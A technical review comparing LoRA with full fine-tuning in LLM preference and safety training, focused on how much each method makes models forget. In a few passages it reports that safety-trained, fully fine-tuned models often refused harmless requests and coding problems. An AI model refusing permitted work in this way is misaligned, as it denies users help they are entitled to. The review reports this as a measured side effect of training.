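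The comparison with full fine-tuning isn't perfectly matched either, because the LoRA models trained for 100 steps and the published checkpoint for the equivalent of 40. However, AlpacaFarm chose that checkpoint by its simulated win rate and found that full fine-tuning did best with a fairly short run.

The scale α mattered more than the choice of penalty. Sun and colleagues used α = 64, which at rank 8 multiplies BA by 8. With α = 1, the multiplier was 1/8 and the win rate fell by about 6 points, more than half of PPO's gain over instruction tuning. A badly scaled LoRA run could therefore appear to preserve old abilities because it had learned little.

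Removing the KL penalty didn't lower the win rate, but it let the model drift further from the starting model. The true KL divergence, measured on 28,000 tokens, rose throughout training under every penalty. By step 180, it was about six times as high without a penalty as with the standard one, so LoRA did not replace the penalty in keeping outputs close to the starting model. The best win rates came at a divergence of roughly 0.05 to 0.12 per token, and they dropped considerably when divergence went well beyond that range.

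Sun and colleagues conjectured that LoRA regularises the model by leaving most of its weights frozen. To test this, they would have needed to remove the penalty under full fine-tuning as well and see whether the results got worse. They could not run this experiment because they had no access to a machine with eight GPUs, and they acknowledged that the regularising effect therefore remained a hypothesis.

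### Factual accuracy after PPO

The paper's only direct evidence on retention comes from biographies. The team asked each model for biographies of 183 people and scored them with FActScore, which splits a text into individual factual claims and calculates the share that are true. PPO with full fine-tuning lowered this share by 5.2 points. PPO with LoRA lowered it by 0.3 points with the KL penalty, 1.3 with no penalty and 1.5 with the Jensen-Shannon penalty.

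PPO also made the biographies longer, and a longer biography has to include lesser-known facts. This probably explains some of the lost precision but not all of it. Without a penalty, the LoRA model's biographies were 88% as long as the fully fine-tuned model's, yet it lost only a quarter as much precision.

It's less clear that the fully fine-tuned model had forgotten anything. Multiplying the number of facts by the precision gives about 13 true claims per biography, compared with fewer than 8 before PPO. False claims rose from about 12 to 24. It seems more likely that the model had learned to make more claims, including ones outside its knowledge, than that it had lost knowledge. The test produced one score per configuration, with no error bars, and the fully fine-tuned model came from another team's training run.

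### Alignment quality across tasks and model sizes

Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues at Google tested LoRA's alignment quality much more widely in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). Their method, PERL, applies LoRA to both the reward model and the reinforcement learning stage. They put adapters on all the attention matrices, kept the KL penalty, and trained with a simpler algorithm than PPO. The policies in each comparison used the same reward model.

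These results are for PaLM 2 S, the largest of the three text models trained. A larger PaLM 2 model judged the answers. The harmlessness row gives the share of harmless answers, the next three rows give win rates against the instruction-tuned model, and the last row gives the share of correct actions in operating an Android phone.

| Task | Before RL | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 1 |
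|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 75.5% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 98.2% |
| Helpfulness | 50% | 63.0% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| Summarising Reddit posts | 50% | 87% | 86.5% | 85% |
| Summarising messages | 50% | 73.2% | 75.5% | 73.1% |
| Phone operation | 77.7% | 81.6% | 86.4% | 77.7% |

At rank 16, LoRA roughly matched full fine-tuning and did better at operating a phone. At rank 1, it still did very well on harmlessness but did not improve phone operation. The paper's main comparison uses LoRA's best rank for each task, which slightly favours LoRA. LoRA did somewhat worse at answering questions about images, where the Gemini Pro model gained 3.9 points with LoRA at its best rank and 5.5 with full fine-tuning.

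Sidahmed and colleagues describe LoRA as falling only marginally short of full fine-tuning on the smallest model, PaLM 2 XXS. That understates the gap on Reddit summaries, where full fine-tuning raised the win rate from 16.0% to 48.4% and LoRA raised it to only 31.7%. But reinforcement learning with LoRA used 74% to 80% of the peak memory that full fine-tuning needed and ran up to 1.3 times as fast.

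Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, also found lower accuracy with LoRA than with full fine-tuning on a small model. They trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, using the correct label as the chosen answer and the wrong one as the rejected answer. After DPO, accuracy was 90.05% with full fine-tuning and 88.48% with rank-8 LoRA, from one run each.

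Neither team tested whether the models kept abilities outside the training task, so their results don't show whether LoRA reduces forgetting. The results do mean that training a large model with LoRA need not reduce alignment quality much.

### How data, method and starting model change the outcome

In *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques*, Thakkar and colleagues (2024) ran more than 300 experiments with LoRA and QLoRA, which saves further memory by storing the frozen weights at low precision. They trained four 7-billion-parameter models: LLaMA-1 and Mistral, which were only pretrained, and their instruction-tuned counterparts, Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct. They compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, using the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of two datasets.

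The two datasets were HH-RLHF, where many of the harmless answers decline to respond, and BeaverTails, where the safe answers are more informative. This table shows QLoRA results after training on harmlessness. MMLU tests general knowledge and BBH tests reasoning. The toxicity score comes from a classifier applied to continuations of 1,000 highly provocative prompts, and higher scores mean safer text.

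| Model and training | MMLU | BBH | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before training | 59.0% | 39.5% | 1.26 |
| DPO on HH-RLHF | 48.4% | 14.9% | 3.20 |
| DPO on BeaverTails | 59.0% | 40.2% | −3.70 |
| Supervised on BeaverTails | 58.3% | 40.9% | 1.86 |
| Mistral-Instruct, before training | 53.5% | 38.5% | 1.27 |
| DPO on HH-RLHF | 52.7% | 37.8% | 2.66 |
| DPO on BeaverTails | 52.9% | 39.2% | 3.52 |
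| Supervised on BeaverTails | 51.8% | 36.6% | 1.98 |

The pretrained Mistral lost well over half its BBH score when trained with DPO on HH-RLHF, even though only low-rank adapters were updated. Mistral-Instruct lost less than a point on the same data. The kind of damage to the pretrained model also depended on the dataset. HH-RLHF made it safer but much worse at reasoning, while BeaverTails left its benchmark scores, including MMLU, intact but made its continuations more toxic.

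Thakkar and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model is a poor starting point for DPO because DPO uses the model's own probabilities to represent the reward. They recommend instruction tuning first. QLoRA's low precision may explain part of the toxicity result, since the same BeaverTails harmlessness run scored 0.64 with ordinary LoRA. But training on the helpfulness part of BeaverTails lowered the score to about −9.4 with either method.

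On Mistral-Instruct, DPO did better than supervised fine-tuning on all three measures, but the choice of loss may not explain the whole gap because the training setups also differed. DPO used adapters of rank 16 on all seven matrices in each layer, while supervised fine-tuning used rank 64 on only two, with a different scale and learning rate.

Combining helpfulness and harmlessness data caused further problems. With DPO on BeaverTails, Mistral-Instruct's toxicity score (higher is better) rose from 1.27 to 3.52 after harmlessness training alone and to 2.17 after helpfulness training alone, but fell to −0.03 after training on both together. All the runs lasted 700 steps, so the mixed run included fewer examples of each kind. That can't fully explain why it scored below the original model, and conflicting preferences are a more likely cause.

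The study provides considerable evidence about when LoRA training goes wrong, but it included no full fine-tuning runs, so it can't show whether full fine-tuning would have done worse.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA under DPO

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on three instruction-tuned models. They trained each model both ways, using DPO on about 4,000 examples of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a model. They also trained each model with full fine-tuning on a mix of this safety data and 12,000 helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF.

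The second column of the table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three test sets, so lower is safer. The other columns show scores for general knowledge, mathematics and coding.

| Model and training | Successful attacks | MMLU | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before DPO | 37.0% | 70.4 | 71.2 | 80.9 |
| Full, safety data | 6.7% | 70.0 | 66.4 | 80.6 |
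| Full, safety and helpfulness data | 17.4% | 70.5 | 69.2 | 82.6 |
| LoRA, safety data | 20.1% | 70.2 | 71.6 | 81.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before DPO | 17.9% | 54.5 | 45.8 | 68.6 |
| Full, safety data | 3.7% | 11.8 | 45.8 | 67.4 |
| Full, safety and helpfulness data | 16.6% | 55.0 | 47.4 | 64.5 |
| LoRA, safety data | 9.8% | 54.4 | 46.2 | 67.8 |
| Mistral-7B, before DPO | 53.5% | 56.8 | 10.0 | 40.2 |
| Full, safety data | 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 21.7 |
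| Full, safety and helpfulness data | 17.3% | 53.0 | 11.4 | 38.7 |
| LoRA, safety data | 27.9% | 55.1 | 11.8 | 38.5 |

On the same safety data, LoRA avoided every large loss that full fine-tuning caused, but it also blocked fewer attacks on all three models. A weaker or shorter full fine-tuning run might have produced much the same results. Mou and colleagues did not vary the strength of training, so their results don't give a trade-off curve for each method.

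The full fine-tuning runs with added helpfulness data provide a partial check, because their safety was closer to LoRA's. On Llama, LoRA was considerably safer than these runs, with similar general scores. On Qwen and Mistral, these runs were safer than LoRA but somewhat worse on some of the general tests. LoRA's clearest practical advantage in these experiments is that it avoided a collapse without helpfulness data.

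The collapse may reflect refusals rather than lost knowledge. MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25, yet the fully fine-tuned Llama scored 11.8 while its mathematics score did not change. Mou and colleagues looked through the answers and found that such models often refused harmless requests. Mistral's losses were broader and included coding.

The study's results also cast doubt on the idea that LoRA protects abilities by making smaller changes to the weights. In most layers, LoRA changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did, as measured by the square root of the sum of squared changes. But after supervised training on refusals, LoRA had shifted the model's internal activations less than full fine-tuning had on ordinary prompts, and more on jailbreaks.

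Mou and colleagues attribute this to the direction of the weight change. They took the eight input directions that each original matrix amplifies most and compared them with the eight main directions of the change. The largest overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was usually below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They conclude that LoRA puts safety in a subspace nearly orthogonal to the model's existing abilities.

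The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion. The largest overlap between two sets of eight random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space is typically only about 0.04, so LoRA's low values are not far from what chance would produce. A full-rank matrix also acts on every input direction, and abilities may well depend on directions outside its top eight. The high overlap under full fine-tuning is more informative, because chance can't explain it.

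Studies disagree about how rank affects retention. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that rank 1 gave the best balance between safety and reasoning, and that a rank higher than the new task needs makes the model worse at the old one. Mou and colleagues found only slight effects, and in the other direction, since very small ranks reduced general ability more, while very large ones weakened the safety gain. The right rank probably depends on what the model has to learn. Refusing harmful requests may take only a simple change, which would fit Sidahmed and colleagues' finding that rank 1 was enough for harmlessness but not for operating a phone.

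## LoRA against full fine-tuning at equal learning

Mou and colleagues found that LoRA kept more general ability than full fine-tuning but also blocked fewer attacks. LoRA may protect old abilities by confining the weight change to a few directions, or it may forget less only because it learns less in a run of similar length. To tell which explanation is right, researchers have to compare runs that learned the same amount.

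Most of the careful comparisons come from supervised training on code, mathematics, text classification or refusals. The exception is *LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, which also covers reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. It measures learning but not forgetting. None of these studies trained models on preference pairs.

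LoRA restricts the update to a weight matrix in the same way whatever the loss function, so supervised fine-tuning findings about how it works probably hold for DPO and PPO too. The amount of forgetting may differ with PPO, because *Retaining by Doing* found less forgetting with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning. DPO is normally off-policy, so its forgetting is probably closer to that of supervised fine-tuning.

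### Code and mathematics

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained the pretrained model Llama-2-7B on four datasets. Two were raw text, one of Python code and one of mathematical web pages, and they trained on up to 20 billion tokens of each. The other two were questions and answers, one set on programming (73 million tokens) and one on mathematics (103 million tokens), and they made between one and 16 passes over each. For each length of training, they compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, using adapters on every matrix in each layer.

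They measured learning by the share of problems solved on HumanEval (code) and GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), and retention by the average score on three tests of common sense and school science. Each task score in the table is the method's best at any training length, with LoRA at rank 256. The retention scores don't always come from the same run as the task scores.

| Training data | Task score, LoRA | Task score, full | Retention, LoRA | Retention, full |
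|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 22.4% | 26.3% | 61.7% | 54.5% |
| Code, questions and answers | 49.8% | 49.7% | 50.9% (rank 64) | 41.4% |
| Mathematics, raw text | 20.3% | 29.3% | 61.6% | 61.3% |
| Mathematics, questions and answers | 63.4% | 64.2% | 56.7% | 55.9% |

LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning partly because it learns less. At the more common ranks of 16 and 64, LoRA solved only 35.8% and 41.7% of the coding problems after four passes over the programming questions. LoRA generally learned less and forgot less at lower ranks.

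Biderman and colleagues compared the methods at equal learning by plotting retention against task score for every training length. LoRA had the better trade-off on code. At rank 256, it matched full fine-tuning's score on the programming questions and forgot less. On raw code, it also seemed to forget less at any score both methods reached, although it needed 20 billion tokens to reach about the same score as full fine-tuning did with 4 billion.

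On mathematics, full fine-tuning had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. With raw text as training data, the two methods' trade-off curves overlapped at lower scores, but full fine-tuning went on to reach much higher scores without extra forgetting. With questions and answers, full fine-tuning's trade-off was slightly better, and it reached 64.1% after two passes over the data, while LoRA took eight passes to reach 63.4%.

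Only the length of training varies along each curve. Full fine-tuning with a lower learning rate might have produced a better curve, so even the results on code don't completely settle whether LoRA's form is responsible for its advantage.

The experiment closest to preference training used Tülu-v2-mix, about 326,000 examples that include conversations, mathematics and code. After two passes over the data, full fine-tuning did better than LoRA on every measure, including retention. LoRA needed about four passes to learn as much. By six passes, full fine-tuning had forgotten the most. On data like this, stopping full fine-tuning early may protect old abilities about as well as LoRA does.

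Biderman and colleagues also regularised full fine-tuning on the programming questions with two standard methods, weight decay and dropout in the attention layers. Dropout randomly switches off some connections during training. Models trained with either method forgot about as much as with plain full fine-tuning, while LoRA at rank 256 learned as much and forgot less. But weight decay pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards the starting model, so this comparison is weak evidence about a KL penalty.

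### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for a difference in the weights themselves. They used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each piece takes the part of the input along the singular vector v_i, multiplies it by the singular value σ_i, and outputs the result along the singular vector u_i. The pieces with the largest singular values have the most effect on a typical input.

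An intruder dimension is a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix that doesn't resemble any singular vector of the starting matrix. To find intruders, Shuttleworth and colleagues decomposed both matrices and took the ten fine-tuned vectors with the largest singular values. They then computed the cosine similarity between each of these and every starting vector, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A fine-tuned vector y_j counts as an intruder if even its closest match among the starting vectors x_i falls below a threshold ε:

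$$\max_i \cos(y_j, x_i) < \varepsilon$$

An intruder is a mixture of many starting vectors. These vectors already span the whole space, so an intruder isn't a direction that the starting model lacked. In 4,096 dimensions, even the starting vector closest to a random direction typically has a similarity to it of only about 0.06.

LoRA produces intruders because it must fit everything it learns into a few directions, which can then become very strong, while full fine-tuning can spread the change across more directions. Biderman and colleagues found that, for raw code, the change under full fine-tuning had a rank 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA ranks. When Shuttleworth and colleagues examined models from that study, they found intruders in LoRA models with ranks up to 256, but none in a rank-2,048 LoRA model trained on mathematics. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had any among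 their top ten vectors.

To compare forgetting at equal learning, the team then trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on six text classification tasks until LoRA and full fine-tuning had equivalent accuracy. They measured forgetting by how much worse the model became at predicting a sample of its pretraining text. Full fine-tuning caused more forgetting on all six tasks. This is the best evidence here that LoRA's retention doesn't come only from learning less.

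But LoRA's advantage depended on the settings. The team trained rank-8 LoRA on one task at several learning rates, and at high rates it forgot more than full fine-tuning. The number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting but no significant correlation with test accuracy. In the Llama models, the correlation with forgetting was weaker, at 0.59. Fixing the scale α at 8, instead of setting it to twice the rank, also led to more intruders and more forgetting at about the same accuracy.

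Shuttleworth and colleagues tested whether intruders cause forgetting by shrinking the strongest one in each matrix after training. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics at rank 256, cutting these intruders to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. When they shrank ordinary singular vectors of similar strength, forgetting increased. This is good evidence that intruders contribute to forgetting, and that much of their strength isn't needed for the new task.

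Intruders help explain why some LoRA runs forget more than others, but not why full fine-tuning usually forgot more than LoRA, since full fine-tuning had almost none. They may also make LoRA a poor choice for repeated training. When RoBERTa was trained on six tasks in sequence, with each adapter merged into the weights before the next task, intruders accumulated and LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning.

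*Least but not Last* (2026) also reports mixed results. In one setting, LoRA and full fine-tuning both reached about 92.9% accuracy, but LoRA forgot more (6.62 against 5.30). In another, LoRA was more accurate and forgot less (0.43 against 2.69). In the first setting, replacing the ordinary LoRA adapter with fine-tuning of some intermediate singular components of the original weights lowered forgetting to about 2.2 and slightly raised accuracy. Ordinary LoRA therefore doesn't reliably forget less than full fine-tuning, though the form of the adapter can affect forgetting at equal learning.

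### When LoRA learns as much as full fine-tuning

To test how much LoRA can learn when it is tuned well, Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in every condition. In supervised training on instructions and reasoning, high-rank LoRA learned about as fast as full fine-tuning. Low-rank LoRA matched full fine-tuning at first, then fell behind at a point that depended on the rank, probably because a small adapter runs out of capacity.

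In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning. The team had expected this because each answer is rewarded only for being right or wrong, which gives the model at most one bit of information. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so it provided at most about 320,000 bits. Rank-1 adapters on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B have about 3 million parameters in total, which is more than enough to store that information.

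PPO with a reward model also gets one score per answer, so a very low rank may often be enough there too. Sidahmed and colleagues, however, found that rank 1 gained nothing for phone operation. But they put adapters only on the attention matrices, where Thinking Machines found that LoRA does considerably worse. In its supervised tests, attention-only LoRA at rank 256 did worse than feed-forward-only LoRA at rank 128, though both had about 0.25 billion trainable parameters. Adding attention adapters to feed-forward ones made no difference.

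How much information the adapter must learn is less clear for DPO. A preference label carries at most one bit, but the loss trains on every token of both answers, so the model can also learn their style and content. No study reviewed here measures how much adapter capacity that takes.

LoRA also needs a much higher learning rate. Across 14 Llama and Qwen models, the best rate for LoRA was about 9.8 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Preliminary evidence suggested a factor of about 15 for runs under roughly 100 steps. This matters for preference training, which is often short. Sun and colleagues' PPO runs with LoRA, for example, lasted 100 steps.

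### Why a badly tuned run looks like protection

Part of the difference in learning rates comes from how an adapter starts. Adam, the usual optimiser, initially moves every trained number by about the learning rate, η. Under full fine-tuning, each weight in W therefore moves by about η in the first step. Under LoRA, B starts at zero, so its entries move to about η while those of A still have small random values. With the settings Thinking Machines used (α = 32), and in a layer with 4,096 inputs, those values are at most 1/64. At rank k, the first change in any weight is then at most

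$$\frac{32}{k}\times k\times \eta\times\frac{1}{64}=\frac{\eta}{2}$$

The actual change is usually much smaller, because the k terms partly cancel. This doesn't fully account for the factor of ten, because LoRA's steps grow as B grows. Thinking Machines has no complete explanation for it either.

Training both methods at the same learning rate can make LoRA look protective, whichever method the rate suits. At a rate that suits full fine-tuning, LoRA will probably learn less and forget less, much as a low α held back learning in Sun and colleagues' experiment. A rate that suits LoRA may be ten times too high for full fine-tuning, which can then cause damage that a better-tuned run would avoid.

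Some of the evidence above has this problem. Biderman and colleagues list the same learning rate, 10⁻⁵, for LoRA and full fine-tuning on raw code, which may help explain why LoRA learned so slowly there. LoRA learned faster on the programming questions, where its rate was 10 to 20 times higher, and still forgot less than full fine-tuning, so unequal tuning probably doesn't fully explain why it forgets less.

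### Safety training of reasoning models

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured both safety and the loss of reasoning ability. They took three models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, that had learned to reason step by step from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and trained each to refuse harmful requests using supervised examples instead of preferences. Full fine-tuning ran for five passes over the data, while LoRA ran for ten, at rank 1 and only on the feed-forward matrices.

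After every pass through the training data, the study measured safety on 310 harmful requests, with another model judging the answers. It measured reasoning on competition mathematics, difficult science questions and two coding tests. Full fine-tuning made the models much safer but lowered their reasoning scores. LoRA reached similar safety while keeping reasoning close to the starting model's, with slight drops in a few cases, such as the 14-billion-parameter model's coding.

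LoRA reached similar safety to full fine-tuning, so learning less can't explain its better reasoning. But Xue and Mirzasoleiman used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for both methods, and by Thinking Machines' tenfold rule that rate can't have suited both. If it was too high for full fine-tuning, a lower rate might have preserved more reasoning at the same level of safety. They plotted results after every pass through the training data, which accounts for different lengths of training but not different learning rates.

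Over-refusal may also explain some of the loss in reasoning. Every training example contained the thought "I should not answer this question!" followed by a refusal. Xue and Mirzasoleiman note that the fully fine-tuned models often refused coding problems too, and scored higher when the evaluation started the answer for them, which forced them to write code. Mou and colleagues saw similar refusals after DPO. LoRA still did better in these tests, but this may be more because it limited refusals than because it preserved reasoning ability.

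Xue and Mirzasoleiman also offer a theory of why a low rank helps, based on linear regression. Their new task's data contains a little noise along the directions that the old task uses. Weights along those directions only add error on the new task, so full fine-tuning eventually erases them. A LoRA adapter can change only k directions. If the new task needs k_new of them, the remaining k − k_new can erase only that many of the old task's directions, starting with the strongest. The loss on the old task is then approximately bounded by

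$$L_{\text{old}} \lesssim C\,\frac{k-k_{\text{new}}}{d_{\text{old}}}$$

C is the loss of a model that always outputs zero. The number d_old measures how many directions the old ability is spread across. It equals the sum of the squared singular values of the old task's weight matrix, divided by the largest squared value. With five surplus ranks and a d_old of 100, the old task's loss would be at most about 5% of C. If the old ability relied mostly on one direction, the same surplus could destroy that ability.

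The theory predicts that LoRA helps less when the old ability is simple. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman gave the same safety training to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, and tested it on basic language tasks, LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off. This fits the prediction, although the model was also much smaller than the others. LoRA may also fail to give a good trade-off in preference training, which often starts from an instruction-tuned model.

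The theory compares only models trained to the end. In linear regression, gradient descent fits strong signals quickly and weak noise slowly, so if the noise is weak enough, full fine-tuning learns the new task well before it erases the old one. Stopping then could preserve the old task without LoRA. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect less forgetting from LoRA in a long training run, but not necessarily at equal learning.

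### Reducing the forgetting that remains under LoRA

*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that ordinary LoRA improved performance on the new task but substantially reduced it on the source domain. Its remedy, LaLoRA, penalises each change to the adapter according to its estimated importance for old abilities. The simplest version recovered roughly 4 percentage points. Stronger penalties reduced forgetting further but also reduced or slowed learning. The estimate uses a sample of data representing the old abilities, and a broader sample protected them better.

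Wi and Park (2026), in *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, blame forgetting on the growth of the adapter's singular values. Their method, SCLoRA, writes the adapter as a product UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds its singular values. After an update, the method clips each value s_n to a limit taken from the singular values of the original matrix:

$$s_n \leftarrow \min(\max(s_n, 0), \bar\sigma)$$

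An extra term in the loss keeps the columns of U and V close to perpendicular, so that the numbers in Σ behave like singular values. The method adds only k parameters per matrix.

The table compares LoRA with SCLoRA. In MRPC, the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in SST-2, whether a review is positive. For RoBERTa, the pretraining score is accuracy on text from BookCorpus, part of its pretraining data, so higher is better. For the Llama models, it is perplexity on a collection of books. Perplexity rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, so lower is better.

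| Model and new task | New-task accuracy, LoRA / SCLoRA | Pretraining score, before / LoRA / SCLoRA | Largest adapter singular value, LoRA / SCLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, MRPC | 89.1% / 90.3% | 61.6% / 3.8% / 32.0% | 3.39 / 0.94 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 94.8% / 95.4% | 61.6% / 32.4% / 51.3% | 12.12 / 0.45 |
| LLaMA-7B, common sense | 74.7% / 79.4% | 6.66 / 8.69 / 7.79 | 13.16 / 5.09 |
| Llama-2-7B, common sense | 77.6% / 81.0% | 6.61 / 11.36 / 8.29 | 21.46 / 8.70 |

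SCLoRA learned more and forgot less in every row, so weaker training can't explain why it forgot less. Ordinary LoRA almost destroyed RoBERTa's original ability on MRPC. But the comparison has no full fine-tuning runs, so it can't show whether LoRA forgets more than full fine-tuning.

The evidence that large singular values cause the forgetting is weaker. With ordinary LoRA, the largest singular value was more than three times as high on SST-2 as on MRPC, yet the model forgot much less on SST-2. Size alone therefore predicts forgetting poorly across tasks, and *RL's Razor* also found that measures of weight change are poor predictors of forgetting.

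Wi and Park also give a mathematical argument. They approximate how well the weights fit the pretraining data, measured as a log-probability, as a quadratic function of the weight change from the starting model. The fit then falls by at least ½λ_min Σσ_n², where the σ_n are the singular values of the weight change and λ_min is the curvature in the direction to which the model is least sensitive. (Their published bound omits the ½ and takes the square root of the sum, which doesn't follow for small changes.) Large networks usually have directions that hardly matter, so λ_min is close to zero and the guaranteed drop is tiny.

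The SCLoRA paper's ablation suggests that much of the method's benefit comes from how the adapter represents the weight change, not from clipping, which limits the size of that change. A version that kept the UΣVᵀ form and the near-perpendicular columns but didn't clip the singular values raised the pretraining score from 3.8% to 17.6% on MRPC, about half of SCLoRA's full improvement, and from 32.4% to 49.7% on SST-2, over 90% of the improvement.

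## Regularisation, LoRA, distillation and weight averaging in one comparison

The experiments described so far each test one or two defences, and their models, data and measures differ too much to rank the defences. Lin and colleagues (first released 2023, final version 2024) tested most of the common defences on a single model. They ran each one at several strengths and plotted preserved ability against reward, which gives a trade-off curve for every method. Weight averaging, which mixes the model's weights from before and after preference training, nearly always gave the best curve.

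### One model and one set of answers

The team chose OpenLLaMA-3B because its pretraining data, which replay needs, is public. They tuned it on ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, to get the starting model θ0. They then trained θ0 on the helpfulness and harmlessness preference data in HH-RLHF.

They measured alignment quality by the score from their own reward model, and forgetting in three areas:

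- **Common-sense question answering:** accuracy on four sets of multiple-choice questions (ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, RACE and PIQA).
- **Reading comprehension:** F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, on SQuAD and DROP.
- **Translation:** BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, from French to English.

The main experiments used rejection sampling fine-tuning over ten rounds, each with 2,048 prompts and 32 answers per prompt. About 20,000 of the roughly 655,000 answers were chosen. To test a defence, the team started again from θ0 and fine-tuned it with the defence applied, using the answers collected during those rounds.

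This procedure trains the model on the same answers under every defence. If a heavily penalised model had to write its own answers, they would probably be worse, and its low reward would partly reflect the data it trained on. But the second stage is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of answers, most of them written by later versions of the model, so it is off-policy. *Retaining by Doing* found that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the defences might rank differently if each model trained on its own answers.

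The table lists what the team varied for each defence. The PPO penalty belongs to a separate experiment, described below.

| Defence | Setting varied | Values tried |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Rounds completed | 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10 |
| L1 penalty on weight change | Weight λ | 0.04, 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 1 |
| L2 penalty on weight change | Weight λ | 0.01, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.1 |
| LoRA | Rank and placement | Ranks from 16 to 512 |
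| Distillation | Weight λ | 0.00001, 0.001 and 0.1 |
| Replay | Pretraining text per unit of alignment data | 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 |
| KL penalty in PPO | Coefficient β | 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 |
| Weight averaging | Mixing ratio α | From 0 to 1 |

### Penalties on weight change, and LoRA

The L1 and L2 penalties act on the weights themselves. The two objectives are

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert_2$$

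The published formulas have a plus sign before each penalty, which would reward drift, but in practice the team added the penalty to the fine-tuning loss.

The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes in the weights, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose training could achieve the same result by moving one weight by 0.2 or two weights by 0.1 each. The L1 norm is 0.2 either way, but the L2 norm is 0.2 for the single change and about 0.14 for the two smaller ones. An L2 penalty therefore favours spreading a change over many weights, while an L1 penalty tends to leave many weights unchanged.

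The same λ produces penalties of very different sizes in the two formulas. If each of 3 billion weights moved by 0.00001, the L1 norm would be 30,000 and the L2 norm about 0.55. At λ = 0.04, the L1 penalty would add 1,200 to a loss that is normally a few nats, so the team probably averaged it over the weights.

Both penalties treat all weights as equally important, so a small change to a weight that French translation depends on adds no more to the loss than the same change to a weight that hardly matters.

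For LoRA, the team first put adapters only on the feed-forward matrices and tried ranks from 16 to 512. Only rank 512 reached a reasonable reward. With adapters on the attention matrices as well, rank 16 was enough. This seems to conflict with Thinking Machines' finding that adding attention adapters to feed-forward ones gave no benefit. The learning rate may explain the difference, as discussed below.

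### Distillation as a penalty, and where it came from

Lin and colleagues used the starting model as the teacher and penalised the squared difference between its outputs and those of the model in training:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\lVert\pi_\theta(x)-\pi_0(x)\rVert_2^2$$

The idea goes back to image recognition. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, wanted to teach an existing image classifier a new task when the old training images were no longer available. Their method begins by running the new task's images through the original network and recording the probabilities it gives to the old labels, even though those labels may not fit the images at all. Training then minimises the usual loss on the new task plus a distillation loss:

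$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} - \lambda\sum_i p'_i \log q'_i, \qquad p'_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Here p is the recorded probability of an old label, q is its current probability, and q′ is computed from q in the same way as p′ from p. Raising the temperature T makes small probabilities count for more. With T = 2, which Li and Hoiem used, recorded probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. The teacher's probabilities are fixed, so minimising this loss is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the softened teacher to the softened student. The RLHF penalty uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction.

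In one test, Li and Hoiem taught a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to identify bird species. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 57.0% to 50.9% with plain fine-tuning, but only to 54.7% with their distillation method. Distillation didn't reduce accuracy on birds, which was 57.7%, compared with 57.0% with plain fine-tuning.

The method did much worse when the new images were handwritten digits. ImageNet accuracy then fell from 57.1% to 49.8% with distillation and to 47.0% with plain fine-tuning. The network's outputs on digits contain little information about how it classifies photographs of dogs and furniture, so matching those outputs does little to preserve that ability. Similarly, if the prompts in preference training never call for French, matching the original model's outputs on them does little to preserve its French.

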